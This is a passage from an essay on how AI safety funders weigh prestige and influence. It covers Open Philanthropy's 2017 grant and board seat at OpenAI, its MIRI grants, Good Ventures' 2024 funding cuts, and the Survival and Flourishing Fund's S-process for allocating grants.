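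A much larger replication supports only part of this account. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) examined more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that early winners again did better later, mainly because they applied more often. The full paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, reports that 26% of early winners later won again, compared with 15% of early losers. Close to the funding line, the rates were 20% and 18%, with about a 9% chance that the true effect was zero or negative. The researchers found no consistent sign that reviewers favoured people with earlier grants. But they followed applicants only within a single funder, so they would have missed anyone who lost at one and won at another.

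The replication weakens the case that an earlier award brings an applicant undeserved favour. But it gives grantmakers no reason to count the lack of an award against someone, since some people with equally good proposals narrowly lost and didn't apply again.

Prestige can also hold back people who lack it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied life-science fields after an eminent researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more (8.6% more in a working-paper version covering 452 deaths). The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their new papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that eminent researchers tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

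This is an argument against letting the most eminent person in a field decide which newcomers deserve money. It doesn't show that funding the stars was a mistake, since their own work may have been excellent.

### When funders know the applicants

All these studies come from large, established systems, and some of their lessons apply to AI safety better than others. Most of them judge success by citations or later grants, which are poor measures of how much a project reduces the risk from AI. Famous people may also be cited partly because they are famous, which would make prestige look like a better predictor of quality than it is.

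AI safety applicants also tend to have shorter track records. The NIH comparison used five years of publications, but a recent graduate may have one paper or none. Affiliation is then one of the few things a funder can assess, though it distinguishes poorly between applicants because the field recruits heavily from elite universities.

The biggest difference is probably personal acquaintance. A grantmaker in AI safety may have met an applicant at a conference, know their supervisor and have read their work before the application arrives. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) provides the closest evidence on whether this helps. It studied NIH reviewers assessing projects in their own area and found that they were both better informed and more biased. The benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial strangers could have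 made decisions worse. A chart based on this research in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that reviewers who had cited an applicant's work were better at spotting promising projects.

That is a reason to use grantmakers who know the field, but NIH has a safeguard that a small fund may lack. A whole panel votes on each application it discusses, which limits the effect of one member's fondness for a colleague. An AI safety grantmaker may decide almost alone, after asking a few people for references. If those people know each other, their opinions will overlap. Five referees whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

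Expert reviewers could form a view of the draft before looking up who wrote it, ideally using written scoring criteria. This would reduce the effect of the name while keeping some of the benefit of expertise. It won't always work, because in a field this small an expert can often guess who wrote the draft.

### Who counts as an expert

Using standing as a proxy for quality also requires that somebody has standing on the question. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, examined how effective altruists claim expertise in tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. Their AI safety research draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism and related movements, and 15 more on AI safety. Interviews can show how funders justified their choices, but not whether the resulting grants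 did any good.

Experts already existed in tropical diseases and cultured meat, but effective altruists often preferred their own rankings. One interviewee said of the movement's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught", but thought they had largely made up for it. Some people in the cultured meat industry disagreed, including a start-up founder who complained that effective altruists wanted to form companies without relevant qualifications.

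AI safety had no established body of experts to consult or contradict, and Taillandier and colleagues describe producing academic expertise as the field's main challenge. Academics' standing could even discourage them from acquiring that expertise. A computer science professor told the researchers that working on AI safety would mean losing funding and supporting fewer students. When eminent scientists avoid a topic for that reason, their absence is weak evidence about whether the topic is worth studying. The argument for neglected work also requires that a topic be neglected for bad reasons, such as this one.

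Holden Karnofsky first relied on prestige to judge an early AI safety group, but later concluded that prestige couldn't settle the question. In 2011 he explained why he wouldn't recommend a grant to the group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He agreed with many of its most controversial views but felt he knew too little about AI to trust his intuitions. He therefore looked for endorsements from people who ought to know more, and found few. He told the group's staff that if they had rare insight and ability, "you ought to be able to translate them into impressive achievements/affiliations". He treated achievements and affiliations as interchangeable, although an important theorem would have been much better evidence about the group's research than a university post.

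Open Philanthropy changed its position on both MIRI and AI safety in 2015. By 2016 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than MIRI's staff and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If he was right, he had been waiting for the approval of experts who didn't exist. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14 million between 2016 and 2023.

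Prestige may still have played a part in the change. Karnofsky credited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Bostrom, who led an institute at Oxford. The cause had therefore gained some of the affiliations he had asked for in 2011, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to better arguments and how much to better-known people making them. Open Philanthropy's own investigation consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already publicly expressed concern. They could explain why they were concerned, but they were a poor sample for estimating how many informed people disagreed.

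## Prestige as a route to influence: the 2017 grant to OpenAI

A funder may also back a prominent organisation to gain influence over it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, at $10 million a year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory just over a year old, and it worked mostly on making AI more capable. Its founders included Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Under the deal, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director oversaw the laboratory's safety and governance work.

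Open Philanthropy (2017) publicly justified the grant by saying that it expected the partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

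The page also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were the best organisations to become involved with.

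OpenAI was far from neglected by the usual measure. Open Philanthropy counted OpenAI's other income in the grant's favour, because it dislikes providing too much of any group's budget. But hardly anyone else was trying to buy a seat on a leading laboratory's board for the sake of AI safety, so a defender of the grant could argue that this opportunity was neglected.

The argument for the grant needs four premises:

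- OpenAI would have a large effect on how advanced AI turned out.
- A board seat would give Open Philanthropy real influence over OpenAI.
- The money wouldn't do much to speed up the technology that the seat was meant to make safer.
- The grant wouldn't lend OpenAI a kind of approval that did harm.

Open Philanthropy argued at some length that OpenAI was important and that a seat on its board would be valuable. It said little about how the grant might affect the speed of AI development, except that it expected general support for OpenAI would probably be good in itself. It did not discuss the harm that its approval of OpenAI might do.

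### OpenAI's importance

Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI might transform society within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was a bold forecast in 2017 because OpenAI had no product to sell, but it was right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and KTVU's *Live updates* on a 2026 court case puts the company's value at $852 billion.

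That success increased both the good a board seat could do and the harm that giving the laboratory money and approval could do, so it doesn't show the grant was good.

### What one seat could do

Directors can hire and fire the chief executive and approve changes to an organisation's structure. But a single director is easily outvoted, and late in Karnofsky's term OpenAI had six directors from outside its staff and others who worked there. His influence therefore depended mostly on persuasion.

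Open Philanthropy was hopeful that it could persuade OpenAI's leaders because it thought they largely shared its values. But leaders who already agreed with Karnofsky would have done much of what he wanted without him, and leaders who disagreed strongly could have ignored him, so his board seat would matter most if they were undecided. Open Philanthropy had some reason to think they were, because OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely but had become more open to keeping some breakthroughs secure.

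The grant also covered only three years, although the case for it concerned events up to 20 years away. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped launch a rival company, Anthropic, and he cited a potential conflict of interest. Their relationship, which the 2017 grant page had disclosed, helped end the partnership. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year and seems to have taken Karnofsky's place, but Open Philanthropy no longer had a formal seat.

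On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article, cite the company's explanation that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Although the directors had the legal power to remove him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Toner lost her seat, as Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

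Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, described a series of smaller interactions that had raised doubts about whether Altman could be trusted, as Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports. Both had voted to fire Altman, so neither was a neutral witness. Musk lost the case, but the verdict doesn't settle how well informed the directors were.

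ChatGPT appeared more than a year after Karnofsky left, so Toner's testimony isn't direct evidence about his time on the board. An exchange from 2022 is a better clue. Someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it, and he answered that he didn't know and hadn't signed such an agreement himself. The researcher Wei Dai later argued that he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI. If OpenAI already used these agreements before 2021, a director responsible for overseeing safety and governance had missed a practice that could keep former staff from warning the public.

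Wei Dai was replying to Fowler in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a 2024 LessWrong thread that is one of the fullest public arguments about the grant. Fowler thought the board's failure to remove Altman showed that the grant had achieved little for governance. One reply pointed out that prediction market prices after the firing had implied a substantial chance that Altman would stay out. If so, the board's power was real but uncertain, and the outcome is weak evidence that buying a seat was foolish in 2017.

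Another participant thought that $30 million might still have been a good price for a board seat at the future leader in AI, and that the real mistake was not trying harder to keep it. This is probably the best criticism of how Open Philanthropy handled the partnership. Its own forecast implied that the seat would become more valuable as AI advanced, but the grant didn't secure a lasting right to it. OpenAI might have refused to sell such a right, though, and even a permanent seat would have been one vote among several.

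### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* gave the basic objection to funding OpenAI. People worried about superintelligence had called for work on aligning an AI's goals with human ones before others rushed to make AI more powerful. If such work can help, a new laboratory that advances AI leaves less time for it. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on advancing AI.

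Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year equaled nearly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. Fowler cites a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its spending, which implies a total of about $32 million. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, listed $51 million in expenses for 2018.

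People on the funder's side reply that OpenAI existed before the grant and would have carried on without it. Without the grant, the original backers might have given more, or OpenAI might have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. In the second case, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors.

Critics answer that this compares the grant with the wrong alternative. Their objection holds if OpenAI would have made slower progress without the grant, because it had less money for a while or accepted worse terms from another funder, even if it would have survived.

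The grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI had. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of producing a result that attracts large investors. A laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one such result, and another $30 million raises that to 73%. For a laboratory with $1 billion, the chance is close to 100% with or without the extra $30 million. One defender of the grant, who had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, rejected the comparison. In his experience, investors put money in because of a good story and smaller milestones, so a laboratory didn't need one big success to survive.

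Displacing other donors usually makes a grant less valuable, but here it would be an advantage. If other donors would have given OpenAI the same $30 million, Open Philanthropy got a board seat without adding to OpenAI's budget. The overall effect would then depend partly on what those donors did with the money they saved, but at least some of it would probably have gone to things other than AI research.

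Better safety work could also speed up AI development. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that several of OpenAI's commercial advances began as safety projects. Her examples include scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did foundational work on the feedback method. Karnofsky had planned to encourage alignment research, so even if he had fully succeeded, that research could have improved OpenAI's products and attracted more investment.

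Nobody has a good way to weigh these effects. In one online exchange, a supporter of the grant argued that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be well worth speeding up the race to build AI by 0.001%. The supporter thought the real speed-up was probably much larger, and a critic guessed that 0.1% would be enough to outweigh the gain. Neither had measured the speed-up or the change in focus.

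### The low price of the seat

In 2017, Ben Hoffman made a separate argument about what OpenAI had received for its board seat. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, so Open Philanthropy's contribution was only about 3% of the expected total. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have given up the seat for something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. He therefore thought Open Philanthropy had given up a lot for the seat, while some people thought the small contribution made it a bargain.

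OpenAI never received the full $1 billion. It had said at its launch that Musk alone would eventually give as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, but KTVU puts his contribution in the early years at $38 million. By 2019 OpenAI had raised a total of about $130 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million equaled 23% of that total and was not far short of Musk's contribution.

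Hoffman's argument partly holds because it concerns what OpenAI wanted in 2017, when its leaders may still have expected the billion. But they may have had other reasons to offer a seat. New organisations often give one to a major early backer, and Karnofsky also brought advice and contacts among safety researchers. The low price is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI wanted an endorsement.

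The more OpenAI needed the $30 million, the more likely it is that the grant sped up its research, and the less reason there is to think that OpenAI gave up the board seat in exchange for approval rather than money. A critic who makes both complaints at full strength is assuming that the money was both important and trivial to OpenAI, though the grant could still have done some of each kind of harm.

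Approval can also do harm that the recipient never sought. Fowler thought the grant had helped OpenAI present its products as safe and that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had led people to work there, citing impressions from conferences and job boards. Hao also reports that effective altruist and AI safety forums encouraged people to join the major laboratories. But the forums also recommended DeepMind, which had no such partnership with Open Philanthropy. The grant may have strengthened a wider belief that safety-minded people should work inside AI companies, but it can't fully explain why they did.

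### The comparison with MIRI

By Hoffman's count, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. One of those was a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, a sixtieth of what OpenAI received. Hoffman suggested that OpenAI benefited from this contrast as well as from the money, because a grant of ordinary size would have made it look like just another applicant.

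The gap narrowed seven months later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years.

| | OpenAI, March 2017 | MIRI, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total over three years | $30 million | $3.75 million |
| Average per year | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| Share of the grantee's budget | Nearly a third in 2017, a fifth in 2018 | About half, as a target |
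| Main reason given | Partnership, including a board seat | A very positive review of MIRI's research |

The review concerned "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research hard to judge, and the favourable review helped MIRI win funding partly because the field regarded the reviewer, a machine learning researcher, as outstanding. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but saw a stronger case that it might prove extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other AI safety research.

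Open Philanthropy also explained that it had given MIRI so little in 2016 because it worried that a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended, especially when it had made few grants in the area. By October 2017 it had made several more and was less concerned. Yet in March of that year it had given OpenAI 60 times as much as MIRI's first grant without publicly discussing what that would signal. On its page about OpenAI, it discusses approval only as something that industry laboratories could give to AI safety work, by making the work more respectable.

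A board seat may justify a much larger sum than a research grant, and machine learning experiments cost more than mathematics, so the difference in dollars doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's work was eight times as good as MIRI's. Fowler estimated that the $30 million could instead have run an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget. But Open Philanthropy was already hesitant to provide most of a group's income, so MIRI probably wouldn't have received the money if OpenAI had turned it down.

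### Later judgments

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few years later. He agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about AI risk than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He treated the grant as a separate question, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

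If OpenAI would have existed without the grant, critics can't blame Open Philanthropy for everything OpenAI did afterwards. Defenders also can't credit the grant with OpenAI being better than some imaginary rival, and can count only the difference that the money, the board seat and the approval made.

By 2024, some people who had sympathised with the idea were less positive about the results. In Fowler's thread, one of them said that the attempt to influence OpenAI had looked great in advance but was probably net negative in hindsight, though they were very uncertain about this.

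Paul Christiano made a similar bet in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 15% over the next three years and hoped that better oversight at OpenAI could lower it significantly.

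Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. This makes his position clear to people who read it, but OpenAI can still gain from his reputation. In its announcement, the foundation praised his independence and said that people like him strengthen its governance.

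Neither announcement mentions a grant, which suggests that technical expertise can sometimes get a person onto a board without a funder adding to the company's budget. This doesn't prove that Karnofsky could have had a seat without a grant in 2017, because Christiano had since led alignment research at OpenAI and advised the US government on AI.

### Did the seat change a decision?

Open Philanthropy planned a detailed review after three years, partly to assess whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. No such review appears to be public. According to second-hand reports, people at Open Philanthropy believed the board seat had led to good changes that they couldn't describe because of confidentiality. Directors often have to keep such things private, so the silence isn't suspicious, but outsiders can't give much weight to undisclosed successes.

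The best evidence of influence would be a plan that OpenAI's leaders changed after Karnofsky argued against it. The creation of the for-profit arm in 2019 is an obvious candidate, because Karnofsky was a director and the nonprofit kept control of the new business. Drafts from before and after his comments could show whether he had strengthened that control. Testimony from a director who disagreed with him would be more convincing than his own recollection. Voting records would be less useful, because directors often settle their differences before a vote, so a unanimous decision can hide a large concession.

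A rise in spending on alignment research would be harder to interpret. Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI and cared about the subject, so the budget might have grown without Karnofsky. It would help to know what they had asked for before he arrived and whether they got more afterwards.

The 2023 vote to fire Altman is the clearest case where one seat could have mattered. Four of the six directors supported it, including Toner. If an ally of Altman had held her seat, the vote would have tied three to three and Altman would have stayed. If her seat had been empty, the other three supporters would still have been a majority of the five directors. Crediting the 2017 grant with the decision would require knowing whether Karnofsky helped choose Toner and who would otherwise have held her seat, which outsiders have only guessed at.

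## Reputation as a cost to the funder, and who funds what is dropped

Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI complained that it gave the laboratory the benefit of the funder's good reputation. A grantee's reputation can also affect the donor, who can lose allies and peace of mind by supporting people whom others dislike.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, small areas of work within causes it already supported. They accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also dropped its plans to expand into new causes in the near term. It said rapid growth had "stretched us too thin", because its leaders needed time to engage with each new area. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and accepted that it was probably passing up significant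 opportunities.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy. By that estimate, the cuts came to less than $30 million across all causes, including animal welfare. That was a small share of Good Ventures' giving, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave only slightly more than $30 million in 2025.

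### What Good Ventures dropped

Good Ventures told the affected grantees privately and published no list, so outsiders pieced one together from remarks by grantees and Open Philanthropy's staff.

| Area | Who named it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds: whether AI systems could matter morally | Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive | Good Ventures became open to it in October 2025 |
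| Parts of the rationality community, a movement centred on LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning | Habryka, whose organisation lost funding | The October 2025 update didn't mention it |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Luke Muehlhauser, head of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team | Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range, case by case |
| Wild animals, and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp | Grantees and other commenters | The Navigation Fund, a foundation, committed to sustaining one group's insect work through 2026 |

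Digital minds differs slightly from the other cases. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new area, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to start funding it. Open Philanthropy also didn't regard the October 2025 update as a huge change, because by then it could take many such proposals to other donors.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz discussed the decision at length online. He generally believed the dropped work was valuable in expectation, but he found energy, attention and political influence scarcer than money. Every area used some of them, and he found it harder to use them on work he had doubts about. For instance, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of work on chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

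Burdens of this kind count most heavily against small areas. Suppose each area takes ten hours of a donor's attention a year. An area that receives $100 million then takes six minutes per million dollars, while one that receives $500,000 takes 20 hours per million. A donor short of time will therefore tend to drop small and unfamiliar areas, which are often the ones the argument for neglected work favours.

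Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported, and didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. Open Philanthropy's approval wasn't enough to reassure him, because he had disagreed with the results of too many grants. He first tried to deal with this grant by grant, but he couldn't tell from his first impressions which grants he would come to regret, so he cut whole areas.

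Delegating the choice wouldn't have solved this. Moskovitz had once proposed endowing an independent regranter, but Open Philanthropy's staff told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of San Francisco, where many people disliked him because they thought he had supported the district attorney Chesa Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. A public clarification had helped only a little.

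Another worry was that some areas harmed the whole effective altruism movement. Research on digital minds, for example, could lead people to think that concern about AI depends on machines becoming conscious, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Moskovitz still thought the research was worth doing and hoped someone else would pay for it.

Many readers summed up these reasons as "PR risk". Moskovitz rejected that description as too narrow and took back an earlier comment that readers took as accepting it.

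The distinction matters to other donors. A donor with more time or fewer doubts can take over work that was dropped because of one donor's limited attention or sense of responsibility, and nothing is lost. But if the work damages the movement, the damage may continue whoever pays for it. One participant in the discussion doubted that journalists would care which effective altruist had funded the work. Moskovitz thought several donors could at least share the effort of making and defending the decisions.

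Another participant said that most bad press about effective altruism had concerned work Good Ventures was continuing to fund, such as research on extinction risk from AI. If so, the cuts probably did little to improve anyone's public image, and the case for them depends more on Moskovitz's other reasons.

### Habryka's objections

Habryka argued that the excluded work had attracted some of the field's most capable people and largest donors. He said unusual research on subjects such as decision theory and wild animal suffering had attracted Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb as donors. He thought a movement that avoids socially awkward conclusions would lose people who care about following an argument wherever it leads.

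Moskovitz doubted that these donors would otherwise have stayed away, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and believed its growing number of contentious projects was partly why. Neither he nor Habryka had strong evidence. The example of three donors who like unusual ideas doesn't show how many others those ideas put off, and there is no record of people who never joined. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, took on some of the insect work. That fits both Habryka's view of what attracts such donors and Moskovitz's hope that others would pay for what he dropped.

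Habryka had an interest in the outcome because his organisation, Lightcone, had lost funding, but his complaint about how Good Ventures chose what to exclude doesn't depend on that. He thought it was rejecting particular associations and conclusions as well as topics, so that Lightcone couldn't get a grant even for work that helped with AI safety. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to use broad strokes. Rejecting people for their connections resembles choosing them for their prestige. Both save time, but both can misjudge a project that is better than its connections suggest.

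Broad exclusions can also affect work the donor would have accepted. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they avoided any project that wasn't *obviously* safe for its reputation. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had discouraged people more widely than he intended. Berger agreed that Open Philanthropy would be unable to make a non-trivial part of its most valuable grants, though he wouldn't commit to calling the change "huge".

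A published list would have reduced this effect and shown other donors where the gaps were. Moskovitz withheld details because he expected people in the movement to attack whatever he disclosed. That spared him some arguments, but it made other donors less likely to step in as he had hoped.

### Was right-of-centre work short of money?

The policy exclusion became more important after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024. Muehlhauser told critics that they had exaggerated it. He said Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy but still supported groups that regularly worked with Republicans. He added that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for the advocacy it would not fund, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects that seemed to meet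 its funding bar.

Habryka replied that the team didn't meet most of the people who could do this work well, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Few people will spend a year planning an organisation if they expect the field's largest funder to reject it. Muehlhauser was well placed to know how many strong proposals reached him, but that number may have been small because of the exclusion he was defending.

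Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much other donors could do. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reported "a surprising degree of early success" in working with other funders. Whatever the right figure for 2024, other donors supplied about a fifth of the organisation's total in 2025, so when Good Ventures excludes a project, that no longer rules out nearly all the money Coefficient Giving could offer it.

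### Openings for other funders

When one donor is reluctant to fund certain projects, other donors can find unusually good opportunities. Suppose a large funder supports every project that scores above 5 for impact per dollar, and these projects average 8. A second funder choosing from the rest can expect projects that score 5 at best. If the large funder then drops a few projects for reasons unrelated to their impact, the second funder can support work that averages 8, which is 60% better. Berger expected something like this and told other donors that their opportunities would look stronger.

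This also eases a small donor's worry that Coefficient has already rejected an unfunded project as weak. If the project is in an area Coefficient excludes, it may be unfunded for that reason instead.

The explanation may be only partly right, though. Moskovitz cut areas where conviction was weak and the potential for trouble was high, so the dropped projects may be worth somewhat less on average than the ones he kept. Reputation can also affect impact directly. If officials won't meet a policy group because of its associates, the group will achieve less no matter who funds it.

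The main objection is that several cautious funders may avoid the same things. Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of supporting a controversial project. If they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will say yes. If they read the same newspapers and consult the same advisers, they will tend to decide alike, and that chance falls towards 30%. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expected new donors to put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" and into cautious intermediaries that make similar mistakes.

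Independent funders can also make it easier for harmful projects to find money. If each of the five has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. A participant in the 2024 discussion thought this had happened with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and that the money had quickly paid for things that made other effective altruists look bad. Having many funders therefore helps most with projects whose worst likely result is wasted money, and much less with those that could damage other people's work.

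Berger called reliance on one donor a structural risk, since a single change of mind can affect a whole field, as happened on a small scale in 2024. It can also discourage honesty, because a group with only one possible funder has reason not to criticise that funder. And as Moskovitz complained, a donor who is everyone's main funder gets blamed even for projects they don't support. Having more donors would make things easier for him as well as for grantees.

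### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to get several independent opinions from within one fund. It uses the "S-process" (short for "simulation process"), which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, funders agree on six outside evaluators, called recommenders, to read the applications. The 2025 round had 12 recommenders across a main track and two smaller ones themed around freedom and fairness.

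The process has five main steps:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for every application they want to support. It starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the point where more money would do no good.
2. The recommenders read each other's notes, vote on which applications to discuss and revise their curves.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the funder values letting each one direct the next dollar.
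4. Software hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender the funder values most at that moment, and then to the application that this recommender values most.
5. The funders look at the result and make any final changes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls the recommenders' curves "marginal utility functions".

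Suppose a funder has $240,000 and two recommenders, Asha and Ben. The value each places on a project falls by one point, to a minimum of zero, for every $20,000 the project receives from anyone.

| Project | First dollar's value to Asha | First dollar's value to Ben | Grant if the funder trusts both equally | Grant if the funder trusts Asha more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 4 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
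| Think tank | 6 | 0 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Online forum | 0 | 10 | $120,000 | $60,000 |

If the funder trusts them equally, each directs $120,000. Asha gives her first $80,000 to the laboratory, which lowers the value she places on its next dollar from 10 to 6, the same as at the think tank. She then splits her remaining $40,000 between the two. Ben gives all his money to the forum, because even his last dollar there is worth about 4 to him and Asha's money has already lowered the value he places on giving more to the laboratory.

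In the last column, the funder values the first dollar Asha directs at 10 points and the first dollar Ben directs at 6. Each value falls by one point for every $30,000 that recommender directs. As a result, Asha directs $180,000 and Ben directs $60,000, which halves the forum's grant.

If the funder trusts both recommenders equally, the forum gets the largest grant even though Asha thinks it is worthless. A committee that required both members to agree would have given it nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process that deliberately favours projects at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. This lets one well-informed enthusiast get a neglected project funded, but it also lets a badly mistaken one do so, unless the funder trusts that person less or changes the result at the end.

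### Thirty hours for 200 applications

The process also depends on recommenders having time to form good opinions. SFF expected them to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round, which had around 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. That allows about nine minutes for each proposal. SFF required firm opinions on only 50 of them, which would allow about 36 minutes each if recommenders ignored the rest.

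In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from that round reports spending much more than 30 hours and probably not reading any application in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Most were new to the job and had little training, and by default they lacked information about applicants that professional grantmakers have. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

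Some recommenders also drew curves that didn't match their opinions. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond the first $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after the critic objected. A participant in the round, possibly the same recommender, thought the limit made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall.

The critic also thought recommenders gave too little thought to what other funders would do. Good Ventures is often happy to pay for a group in full and leave flexible donors to support work that it won't fund. A recommender who doesn't know this may give money to a group that didn't need it and miss the chance to fund work that Good Ventures won't.

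SFF's staff corrected several details. They noted that recommenders divide up the proposals, and that separate "speculation grants" get money to urgent projects sooner. Individuals with their own budgets had approved over $8 million of these in April and May 2026. These grants partly address the complaint that the main process takes five months, but they don't give recommenders more time or knowledge. The critic was fairly favourable overall, and estimated that SFF probably achieves over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

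Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, thought the specific criticisms were valid but remained positive about the process. Mowshowitz (2025) had already admitted in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, after that year's round, that substantial reliance on rules of thumb was inevitable. Favouring familiar names is one of the quickest rules of thumb, so a process that allows recommenders to back obscure projects may still favour well-known ones if recommenders have no time to investigate the others.

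### Regranting and the smaller funds

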